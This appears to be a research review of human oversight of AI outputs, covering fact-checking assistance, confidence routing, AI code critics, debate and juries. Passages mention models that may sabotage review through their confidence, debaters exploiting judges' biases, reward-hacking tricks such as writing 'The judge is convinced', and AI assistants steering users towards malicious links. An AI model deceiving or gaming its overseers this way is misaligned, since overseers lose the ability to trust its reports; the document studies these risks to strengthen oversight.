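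| 4. The assistant researches the neutral question in a new conversation, without seeing her verdict. | The exact query and every reply | Everett and colleagues found much less overlap when the AI had not seen the physician's answer; the effect on accuracy is inferred |
| 5. She looks for evidence that another animal came first, and asks whether she would trust each source if it had said the opposite. | Her searches, and the best evidence against her verdict | Tested on opinions, but not on AI errors |
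| 6. She gives a final rating. If she changes her verdict, or keeps it when the assistant's findings contradict it, she says why. | The new rating, probability and reason, stored beside the first verdict | Fogliato and colleagues suggest written reasons for disagreements, but did not test them |
| 7. The developer reveals the hidden information and compares all the verdicts. | Any later change, and what prompted it | Inferred from sequential unmasking |

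Suppose the evaluator writes "don't know" at step 2, leans towards "Accurate" at 70% when she sees the sentence, and ends on "Inaccurate" after finding an earlier report about dolphins. A reviewer can see from the record that her first verdict came from the model and that she changed her mind because of the earlier report. If she had ended on "Accurate" at 95%, the reviewer could check whether she found anything at step 5 that justified the increase. Deciding what the assistant should show her at step 4 is a separate design question.

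The extra steps take time. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, or one every 143 seconds. If recording the extra answers added 30 seconds to each rating, they would complete about 21 an hour. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most demanding designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A developer could also use the full procedure on a random sample and the usual one on the rest, and include some sentences with known errors in both. The developer could then check whether the full procedure catches enough extra errors to justify the time.

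## Showing evidence instead of verdicts

An AI assistant that has checked a claim for an evaluator can show her its verdict, its reasoning, or only the sources it found. If she sees only the sources, she must reach her own verdict. Jain and colleagues compared these options in their fact-checking task, using sentences the AI was unsure about.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task, checked each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached it.

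Overall, the AI was more accurate than individual raters (87.7% against 75.1%). But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used people's votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain from routing cases in this way is

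share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them),

or 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

### Ten displays compared

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at this than they were. Of ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, one worked without assistance, eight saw different parts of the AI's report, and one saw two reports with arguments for opposite verdicts. A full report contained search results, selected quotations, reasoning about each claim, judgments and a confidence score.

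| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. The reasoning and judgments helped raters most when the AI was right and misled them most when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score changed little. Search results without the selected quotations had no clear effect in either case, so the AI's selection of relevant passages seems to have helped.

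The quotations could help even when the AI's verdict was wrong, because the AI may have found good sources and misread them. In the strawberry report, for instance, the summary left out a range that the quotation included, so a rater who saw only the quotations would have had to consider the range herself.

The evidence that the quotations help is weaker than the evidence that the full report does harm. The full report's harm is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The quotation display was the only one of the nine to improve overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023), but if none of the nine had any effect and their results were independent, at least one would differ from the baseline by that much about 19% of the time. The finding that the quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong is also imprecise. Judging from the standard errors reported for other displays, the true effect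 in those cases could be a loss of about five points.

If the effects in the table stayed the same, the full report would be the best choice for accuracy only if the AI were right between 74% and about 76% of the time. Below that range, people would be more accurate with the quotations, and above it, the AI alone would be more accurate than people using the full report.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the AI's errors from 61.4% to 67.1%. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and judgments still did much worse on those errors than those who were unassisted.

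### Practice and the 91.3% result

To combine assisted people with the AI, the researchers ran the quotation display again with 264 people, enough for a majority vote on each sentence. Individual raters were correct on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, and majority votes were correct on 84.5%. Combining the majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, better than the AI alone (87.7%) or the AI with unassisted people (89.3%).

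However, much of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, while the later experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a third wave of experiments, unassisted raters correctly judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% and almost as accurate as the 264 people with quotations.

In that third wave, the quotations no longer helped, and the full report with judgments and confidence reduced accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). When the raters' majority votes were combined with the AI's verdicts, accuracy was 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with quotations, and 88.9% with the full report and confidence. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting assistance as raters improve. But the quotations may never have helped as much as the first comparison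 suggested. Either way, a developer should keep a randomly chosen group of raters unassisted to check whether the assistant still helps or has begun to reduce accuracy.

### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Routing by confidence shows people only the errors that the AI makes when it is uncertain. The AI fact-checker made about 236 errors on the full set, and about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. Nobody reviewed the sentences containing the other 125, which make up about three-quarters of the remaining errors even in the 91.3% result.

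Routing works only if an AI's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it only means that answers given with 77% confidence are right 77% of the time. A model that is right 77% of the time and reports 77% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a developer can't use its confidence to decide which answers people should check.

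Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a much smaller gain from routing in a broader test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They compared GPT-5-mini with paid non-specialist raters on questions about factual knowledge, long texts, difficult science and deception by AI systems. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority of raters 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

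There was little to gain from routing, because the raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was also uninformative where an overseer might need it most, in judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Across 306 conversations, the model was right about 77% of the time, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

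Xu and colleagues suggest instead using the kind of problem to decide whether a person or a model should check for it. In one set of conversations, people noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address. The model detected technical threats, such as suspicious links disguised as educational resources, that people had missed. These patterns come from a few conversations, and a developer would still need to know which kind of threat to look for before choosing between a person and the model.

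Routing by confidence also lets the AI influence which cases people see. If developers suspect a model of sabotage, they should not let its confidence alone exempt its answers from review. They could also send people a random sample of its confident answers. A 5% sample of the 1,638 confident sentences would include only about six of the 125 errors, so it would give a rough estimate of the error rate but miss most of the errors.

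### Showing the two likeliest answers

An assistant can also show more than one possible answer. Xu and colleagues had people answer the questions that GPT-5-mini was least confident about, and showed them the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

| | Questions | No assistance | Two likeliest answers | Gain |
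|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Model's main answer wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly. When its main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 29% of the time.

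Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the standard Jain and colleagues used, because assisted people did no worse than unassisted ones on the questions the model got wrong. People may have checked the suggestions poorly, but they also did poorly on these questions without them. The "unassisted" group could also use other AI tools, as long as it didn't rely on them exclusively, so this was not a comparison of people with and without AI.

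Some cases look more like confirmation bias. When people did not adopt a correct suggestion about a long text, they seemed to have formed a strong opinion on first reading and kept it. On some science and reasoning questions, they seemed to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The researchers inferred this from reading the questions and answers, and did not measure what anyone thought before seeing the suggestions. Randomizing the order of the suggestions would show whether position matters.

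### AI critics

Critics are AI models that look for flaws in another model's output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic to produce critiques that people would rate highly.

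CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each example, but it also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. When contractors could start from its critique and edit it, their reviews were more comprehensive than those they wrote alone, though not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, and included fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments but added their own less often.

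OpenAI later put a more capable reviewer into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes this reviewer, a model that can read a whole code repository and run the code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

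The researchers deliberately made this reviewer miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expected people to ignore a noisy tool. They wanted it to report findings whose expected benefit,

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm,

is as high as possible. Suppose a real bug costs 60 minutes if nobody reports it, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 20. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the reviewer is at least 37.5% sure. It would say nothing about a possible bug that it was 30% sure of.

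When a reviewer avoids false alarms by flagging less, its clean reviews are weaker evidence that the code is sound. Suppose 20% of code changes contain a serious bug. A quiet reviewer catches 60% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of sound changes, while a sensitive one catches 85% and raises false alarms on 40%. After a clean review, the chance of a serious bug is 9.5% with the quiet reviewer and 5.9% with the sensitive one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

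The reviewer and the model that writes the code are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in model-written code. Shared blind spots could explain this difference, but the model's bugs might also be harder to find.

### Does a list of flaws create a first verdict?

Even if a critic never gives an overall verdict, a list of flaws suggests that the output is bad and shows the evaluator where to look, while an empty list suggests that the output is good. The evaluator may treat either suggestion as a hypothesis to confirm.

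The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 professional developers. They reviewed code either without help or starting from an existing review. In some cases ChatGPT had produced that review. In others, the researchers had written it to include every major problem, and ChatGPT had reworded it. On average, developers kept 89% of the issues the AI identified. They also concentrated on the parts of the code that the AI review mentioned, which could lead them to overlook problems elsewhere. ChatGPT's reviews saved no time and did little to help them find serious problems.

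The narrowing of attention is more worrying than the fact that 89% of the listed issues were kept, which is not a bias if most of them were real. An evaluator who checks only listed flaws can't discover what the critic missed. The problem is worse if critics miss some kinds of flaws more than others, as *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) found. Security made up 19.1% of the issues in human reviews but only 2.0% in a sample of 2,000 AI reviews, while code design made up 3.6% of the issues in the human reviews and 16.2% in the AI reviews. A developer who concentrates on the AI's list could spend her time on design and miss a security hole.

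People do not always defer to critics. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Adopting a suggestion means changing the program, whereas the 89% rate is for leaving an AI's comment in a review, which takes no effort. Rating an AI output is closer to leaving a comment in, since agreeing with a critic takes only a click.

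One CriticGPT result shows how hard it is to tell whether critiques inform reviewers or mislead them. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When contractors reviewed an answer alongside a critique that reported a problem, they substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic had selected suspicious answers, so more of them probably were flawed, but some contractors may have been persuaded of flaws that were not there. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a group that reviewed the same answers without the critiques. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases while removing others.

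An evaluator could reduce the problem by looking for flaws before she reads the AI critic's list. Suppose an output has four flaws, the critic lists two, and she has a 50% chance of finding each flaw on her own. If she reads the list first, accepts both listed flaws, and then has only a 20% chance of finding each of the others, she ends up with 2.4 flaws on average. If she searches first, she finds one of the two unlisted flaws on average and gets any listed flaws she missed from the list, for an average of three. No experiment seems to have compared the two orders for people using AI critics. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether AI improves the quality and speed of code review, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias in reviewers and of which kinds of evidence help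 them.

### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

Some evaluators trust an assistant too much and others too little, so the same display may not suit both. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that changed its explanations as its user's trust changed. In sequences of 30 problems, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

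Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the assistant explain why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both kinds of explanation improved final decisions at their intended trust levels. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate.

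The adaptation also helped with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a science-question experiment with 30 people in each group.

| | No adaptation | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These comparisons include only problems on which the person and the AI first disagreed. They also depend on who reached low or high trust, and the explanations could affect that, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

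Simply making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance when their trust in the AI was high, but showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds when their trust was low did not help.

This method would be hard to use in oversight. People in the experiment learned the right answer after every problem, so they had good reason to adjust their trust, but evaluators rarely get such feedback. The method also required a measure of how much the user trusted the assistant. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier problems, their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of their estimation techniques could reliably identify moments of high or low trust.

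A more serious risk arises if the assistant is the model being overseen or might share its faults. An assistant that argues harder for its answer whenever the evaluator becomes doubtful could talk her out of a justified suspicion. It seems safer for the assistant to give reasons against its answer when she is very trusting, though she might then reject some correct answers.

### Selected evidence can be slanted too

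Evidence shown without a verdict can still favour one. In the fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues showed raters the report with the highest quality score among the runs that had reached the AI's majority verdict, and each selected quotation had to support a point in the AI's reasoning. The selection was therefore not neutral, even with the verdict and reasoning hidden. When the AI's confidence was 60%, about 13 of a typical 33 usable runs had reached the opposite verdict, and raters saw none of the quotations chosen in those runs.

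A quotation chosen because it supports a claim can be much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a randomly chosen source supports a true sentence 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. An evaluator who starts at even odds and reads one random supporting source should become 73% sure that the sentence is true. But suppose an assistant reads five independent sources and shows her one that supports the sentence if any of them does. It will find one for nearly every true sentence and for 83% of false ones, so her confidence should rise to only 55%. If she doesn't know how the assistant chose the source, she will be far too confident, even though the quotation is genuine.

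Raters in the experiment resisted misleading selections of quotations to some extent, since the quotations did not significantly reduce their accuracy when the AI was wrong. They could also read the other search results and do their own research. But the AI's training rewarded useful fact-checking, so the result does not show how raters would do against an assistant that chose quotations to deceive them.

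Breaking a task into parts can also introduce a slant. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, and send people the rest. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and did not ask whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method produced wrong final answers in all 17 deception cases tested.

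A developer could make the selection fairer by combining quotations from runs that reached opposite verdicts, without labelling which verdict each quotation supported. This would use work the AI has already done. But it might overemphasize weak evidence when nearly all runs agree, so it makes most sense for uncertain cases like the 280 sentences.

### Reliance is not the same as confirmation bias

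These experiments mostly measured whether people followed the AI when it was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues did not record what raters thought before they saw the assistant, so the quotations could have helped because hiding the AI's verdict reduced automation bias, while confirmation bias stayed the same or even increased. A rater can still read ambiguous quotations in favour of her first judgment, and when the AI's verdict is hidden, she is not told if the AI disagrees with her.

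Srinivasan and Thomason did record a first decision, but their measures, like the usual reliance rates, leave out cases where the AI agreed with that decision, even when the decision was wrong.

Hiding the AI's verdict might matter. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues saw GPT-4's answer first and became more confident in its wrong answers, whereas the raters who saw quotations without the AI's judgment became no less accurate when the AI was wrong. But the tasks, questions and measures all differed, so the comparison can't show that the display caused the difference.

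Researchers could test this directly by asking each rater for a probability before showing her anything from the assistant, then randomly assigning her to see no assistance, quotations alone, or quotations with a verdict. They could then apply the average-log-odds test to cases where the rater's first verdict was wrong. If the log odds for those verdicts rose on average among raters who saw only quotations, the quotations would be strengthening mistakes even without a verdict to copy. Jain and colleagues asked raters how confident they were, but only after the raters had given their ratings, and did not use the answers in their analysis.

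## Showing both sides, and using several judges

An assistant that picks quotations to support one verdict leaves out the case for the other. A developer can instead have a different AI argue for each answer, either in separate statements or in a debate where the AIs can reply to each other. The evaluator then sees objections to her first verdict even if she doesn't think to ask for them.

### How opposing arguments could help, and how they could fail

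With a single assistant, the evaluator who thinks the sentence about elephants and mirrors is accurate would have to think to ask whether another animal was first. In a debate, the second AI is supposed to tell her about the dolphins. It can also object when the first AI stretches an ambiguous source, which may stop her from reading the source too generously herself. If the developer fixes the number of rounds, she can't quit after the first reply she likes. And one of the AIs has to disagree with her, which a sycophantic assistant would not do.

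The benefit of showing both sides depends on the overseer reading both arguments fairly. People in the death-penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues failed to do this with mixed evidence. A debate could even make one-sided reading easier, because the AI arguing for the view she already favors gives her criticisms of the opposing argument.

Two arguments of similar length can also create false balance by making a settled question look open. An AI instructed to argue against an answer will produce a fluent case whether the answer is right or wrong, so the fact that it produced one is not evidence against the answer. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and an evaluator who can't tell a sound argument from a merely clever one finds the two arguments equally good. She should still be 95% sure of the model's answer. If she drops to 60% because there seems to be a lot to say on both sides,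 she is ignoring what she knew about the model's accuracy.

### Reading both arguments before a conversation

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on much the same subjects as in their main experiment. People could chat freely with GPT-3.5 but had no other sources. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read two short arguments that GPT-3.5 had written, one for each answer.

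| | Arguments for both answers | No arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Average move towards the AI's answer, in log odds | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Accepting all of GPT-3.5's direct answers would have given people a score of 75%. People without the arguments did significantly worse than that (p = 0.003), while people with the arguments did not do significantly worse (p = 0.37). However, the arguments did not significantly increase how much accuracy improved over the conversation (p = 0.43).

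In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss on the others. Those questions made up a quarter of the total, so if they account for the whole four-point difference, accuracy on them was about 16 points higher.

The arguments may simply have made people warier of the AI. They moved less towards its answers, but showed no significant improvement in moving towards the right ones in particular. General wariness would also help explain the worse Brier score, the average squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the truth, because doubting a model that is usually right makes a person's probabilities less accurate, even if it helps her catch some errors. For example, if a model is right 75% of the time, someone who gives every one of its answers an 80% chance scores 0.19, while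 someone who gives every answer 60% scores 0.21.

Across both groups, people corrected 72 of GPT-3.5's 192 wrong answers but rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right ones. In 20 of the 72 corrections, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other, or on one that deceives skilfully.

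One of the ten displays that Jain and colleagues compared also gave raters arguments for opposite verdicts, a format the researchers call a one-turn debate. It avoided over-reliance but did not help raters, whereas showing the quotations alone improved accuracy in that round. In both experiments, the AIs wrote their arguments without answering each other, so neither tested rebuttal, the part of debate that its proponents rely on most.

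### Debate when the judge already has a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested full debates on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random.

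The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which adds claims about climate change, reports that people were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The first version breaks down the COVID-19 results, and the differences between its figures match those in the final version.

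| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group but only 4.7 points for sceptics, because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

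Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which people would have weaker opinions. Their five experiments with human judges had 507 participants in total and covered ten scientific developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each person first said which of two general statements was true, for instance whether humans had built aircraft that can fly at the speed of sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

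In one group, 92 people made a choice, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 for the people who read a debate.

The debate group started with lower scores than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. In a simple test, the groups' final scores did not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.25), but there is stronger evidence that they improved by different amounts (p ≈ 0.03).

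It helps to separate people whose first answer was wrong from those whose first answer was right. The published figures allow this for the debate and consultancy groups in Carro and colleagues' experiment and the people with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43% | 13% |
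| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

The advantage of debate over a consultant was that people were much less likely to give up a right first answer. They were no more willing to give up a wrong one. People who heard from a consultant tended to adopt whichever answer it argued for. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when the consultant supported a person's mistaken first answer, the person corrected it only 19% of the time, compared with 75% when the consultant argued against it.

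It is encouraging that people in debates gave up their wrong answers more often than their right ones, since they would have kept both equally often if they had just defended whatever they first thought. But they still kept most of their wrong answers. Among Carro and colleagues' participants who held the false general belief, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. People were also harder to correct when they were more certain. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, people changed a wrong answer 62% of the time when they had low confidence in it and 33% of the time when they had high confidence.

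Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different one on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. An evaluator who learns from a debate that one claim is false may therefore still accept another claim that rests on the same mistake.

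### What debate has to beat

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant's side, so someone who always believed the consultant would have been right only about half the time. In open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, always believing a good model can give better results than any of the debates above. The fact that debate beat an assigned consultant therefore doesn't show that it would help the evaluator more than seeing the model's real answer.

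The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Recchia and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. If the consultants had picked their own answers, agreeing more with the stronger ones would usually have made the judges more accurate.

The detailed COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. When the consultant argued for the truth, people ended up right 84% of the time, and when it argued for a falsehood, 37% of the time. If a consultant is right a share *q* of the time, and people respond to it in the same way, then

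accuracy = 84% × *q* + 37% × (1 − *q*).

When *q* is one half, this gives the 60% that people scored with consultancy. When *q* is above about 70%, the result is higher than the 70.1% they scored with debate. The next table uses the same figures for a model that is right about 75 of 100 claims.

| | Model's errors caught | Right answers rejected | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 0 | 75 |
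| Open consultancy (estimated) | 9.3 | 12.0 | 72.3 |
| Debate (estimated) | 17.5 | 22.4 | 70.1 |

Debate comes last on accuracy, but it catches almost twice as many errors as open consultancy, so a developer who worries more about missed errors than wrongly rejected answers could reasonably prefer it. These estimates assume that people would trust a usually reliable consultant no more than one that is wrong half the time, though they would probably trust it more. The estimates also assume that debate works equally well whichever answer the model believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that AI debaters won more often when they defended a position they already held. If a model believes a wrong answer, the copy assigned to argue for the right one may therefore be less convincing. However, the judge in that study was also an AI, and the questions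 were matters of opinion, such as moral dilemmas, so the effect on human fact-checkers could be different.

Kenton and colleagues made the more relevant comparison in 2024, using weak AI judges. When the stronger model chose which side to argue, debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the model was wrong and worse when it was right, much as in the table. The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues also compared two-sided arguments with something close to open consultancy, but with human judges. They too did better with two-sided arguments only when the model was wrong, but they did no worse when it was right.

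### Debaters that learn a judge's weaknesses

Judges' random mistakes favour neither side and largely cancel out when a developer uses many verdicts for training, but systematic errors don't. If judges tend to prefer longer arguments, for example, training will reward debaters on both sides for writing more. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking and cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting systematic errors. Confirmation bias is one such error, as Irving and Askell warned.

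Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much style alone can sway human judges. They left out confirmation bias because it is hard to induce through text. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to rely on an early framing of the case, fallacies, jargon or extra length. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect, so a judge who considered only the evidence would not have favoured the rewritten side overall.

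Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four styles had a significant effect when the researchers analysed each one separately. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of unselected rewriting might be smaller. The debaters were instructed to use these styles, and a debater trained to win might or might not discover more effective ones.

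People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. This gap may not reflect an advantage for the first speaker, because each story had a fixed speaking order and the two stories in which that side spoke second may have been harder than the other two. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, where the judge was an AI, the advantage went to the second speaker, who could answer the first without facing a reply. Developers can reduce the effect of speaking order by having both sides write at the same time and by swapping the order for half the judges.

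Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had been using manipulation, and they chose that side less often than other people did (48% against 63%). People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Some stories may have had clearer physical evidence, so telling judges to focus on it wouldn't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing this, along with checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before they decide.

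More rounds of debate may help too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models trained to persuade an AI judge, including a deliberately weakened one. When a model argued alone, it learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". The weakened judge was nearly as accurate with an opponent's reply and a further rebuttal as the normal judge was with the opponent's reply alone. The further rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness, at least while the opponent could expose the tricks.

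The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges decided whether to accept an answer that one model proposed and another could criticise. In 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. An evaluator who takes the model's answer as her first verdict would err in the same direction, so adding such a judge would do little to correct her.

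### Voting and discussion among people

A developer can also ask several people to judge the same output. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The majority is right 65% of the time when *p* is 60%, but only 35% of the time when *p* is 40%. Voting strengthens the judges' existing tendency, so it improves verdicts only if the typical judge is right more than half the time.

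Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The groups never met. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident people's votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both improvements). The weighted vote had the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with human judges, but it was right in only two more groups than the simple vote.

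Most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges also did about 13 points better after it. Voting made the improvement look larger because it lowered accuracy when most people were wrong and raised it when most were right. Voting could not correct a bias that most members shared. With a simple vote, groups reached 83% accuracy when most members held the true general belief and 42% when most held the false one.

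Group discussion did not make people more accurate. In a separate experiment, 127 people read debates, gave their answers, and then discussed them in small groups for a few minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Discussing the debate with two AI models, each defending one of the answers, gave no significant improvement either.

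### Diverse juries

The usual proposal for countering judge hacking is to choose judges with different weaknesses. Suppose a misleading style of argument fools 80% of people with one background and 20% of people with either of two others. It would fool the majority in about 90% of three-person juries drawn only from the first group, but in about 30% of juries with one person from each background. A mixed jury is therefore harder to exploit, though a debater could still look for another trick that works on two of the three judges.

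Judges need to differ in the errors they make. Three judges of different ages and nationalities who all assume that the model is right will share that bias. For controversial claims, a developer could include people who start from opposite views, as Rahman and colleagues did, though they had everyone judge alone. For claims on which hardly anyone has an opinion, it may be more useful to hide the model's preferred answer from some of the judges.

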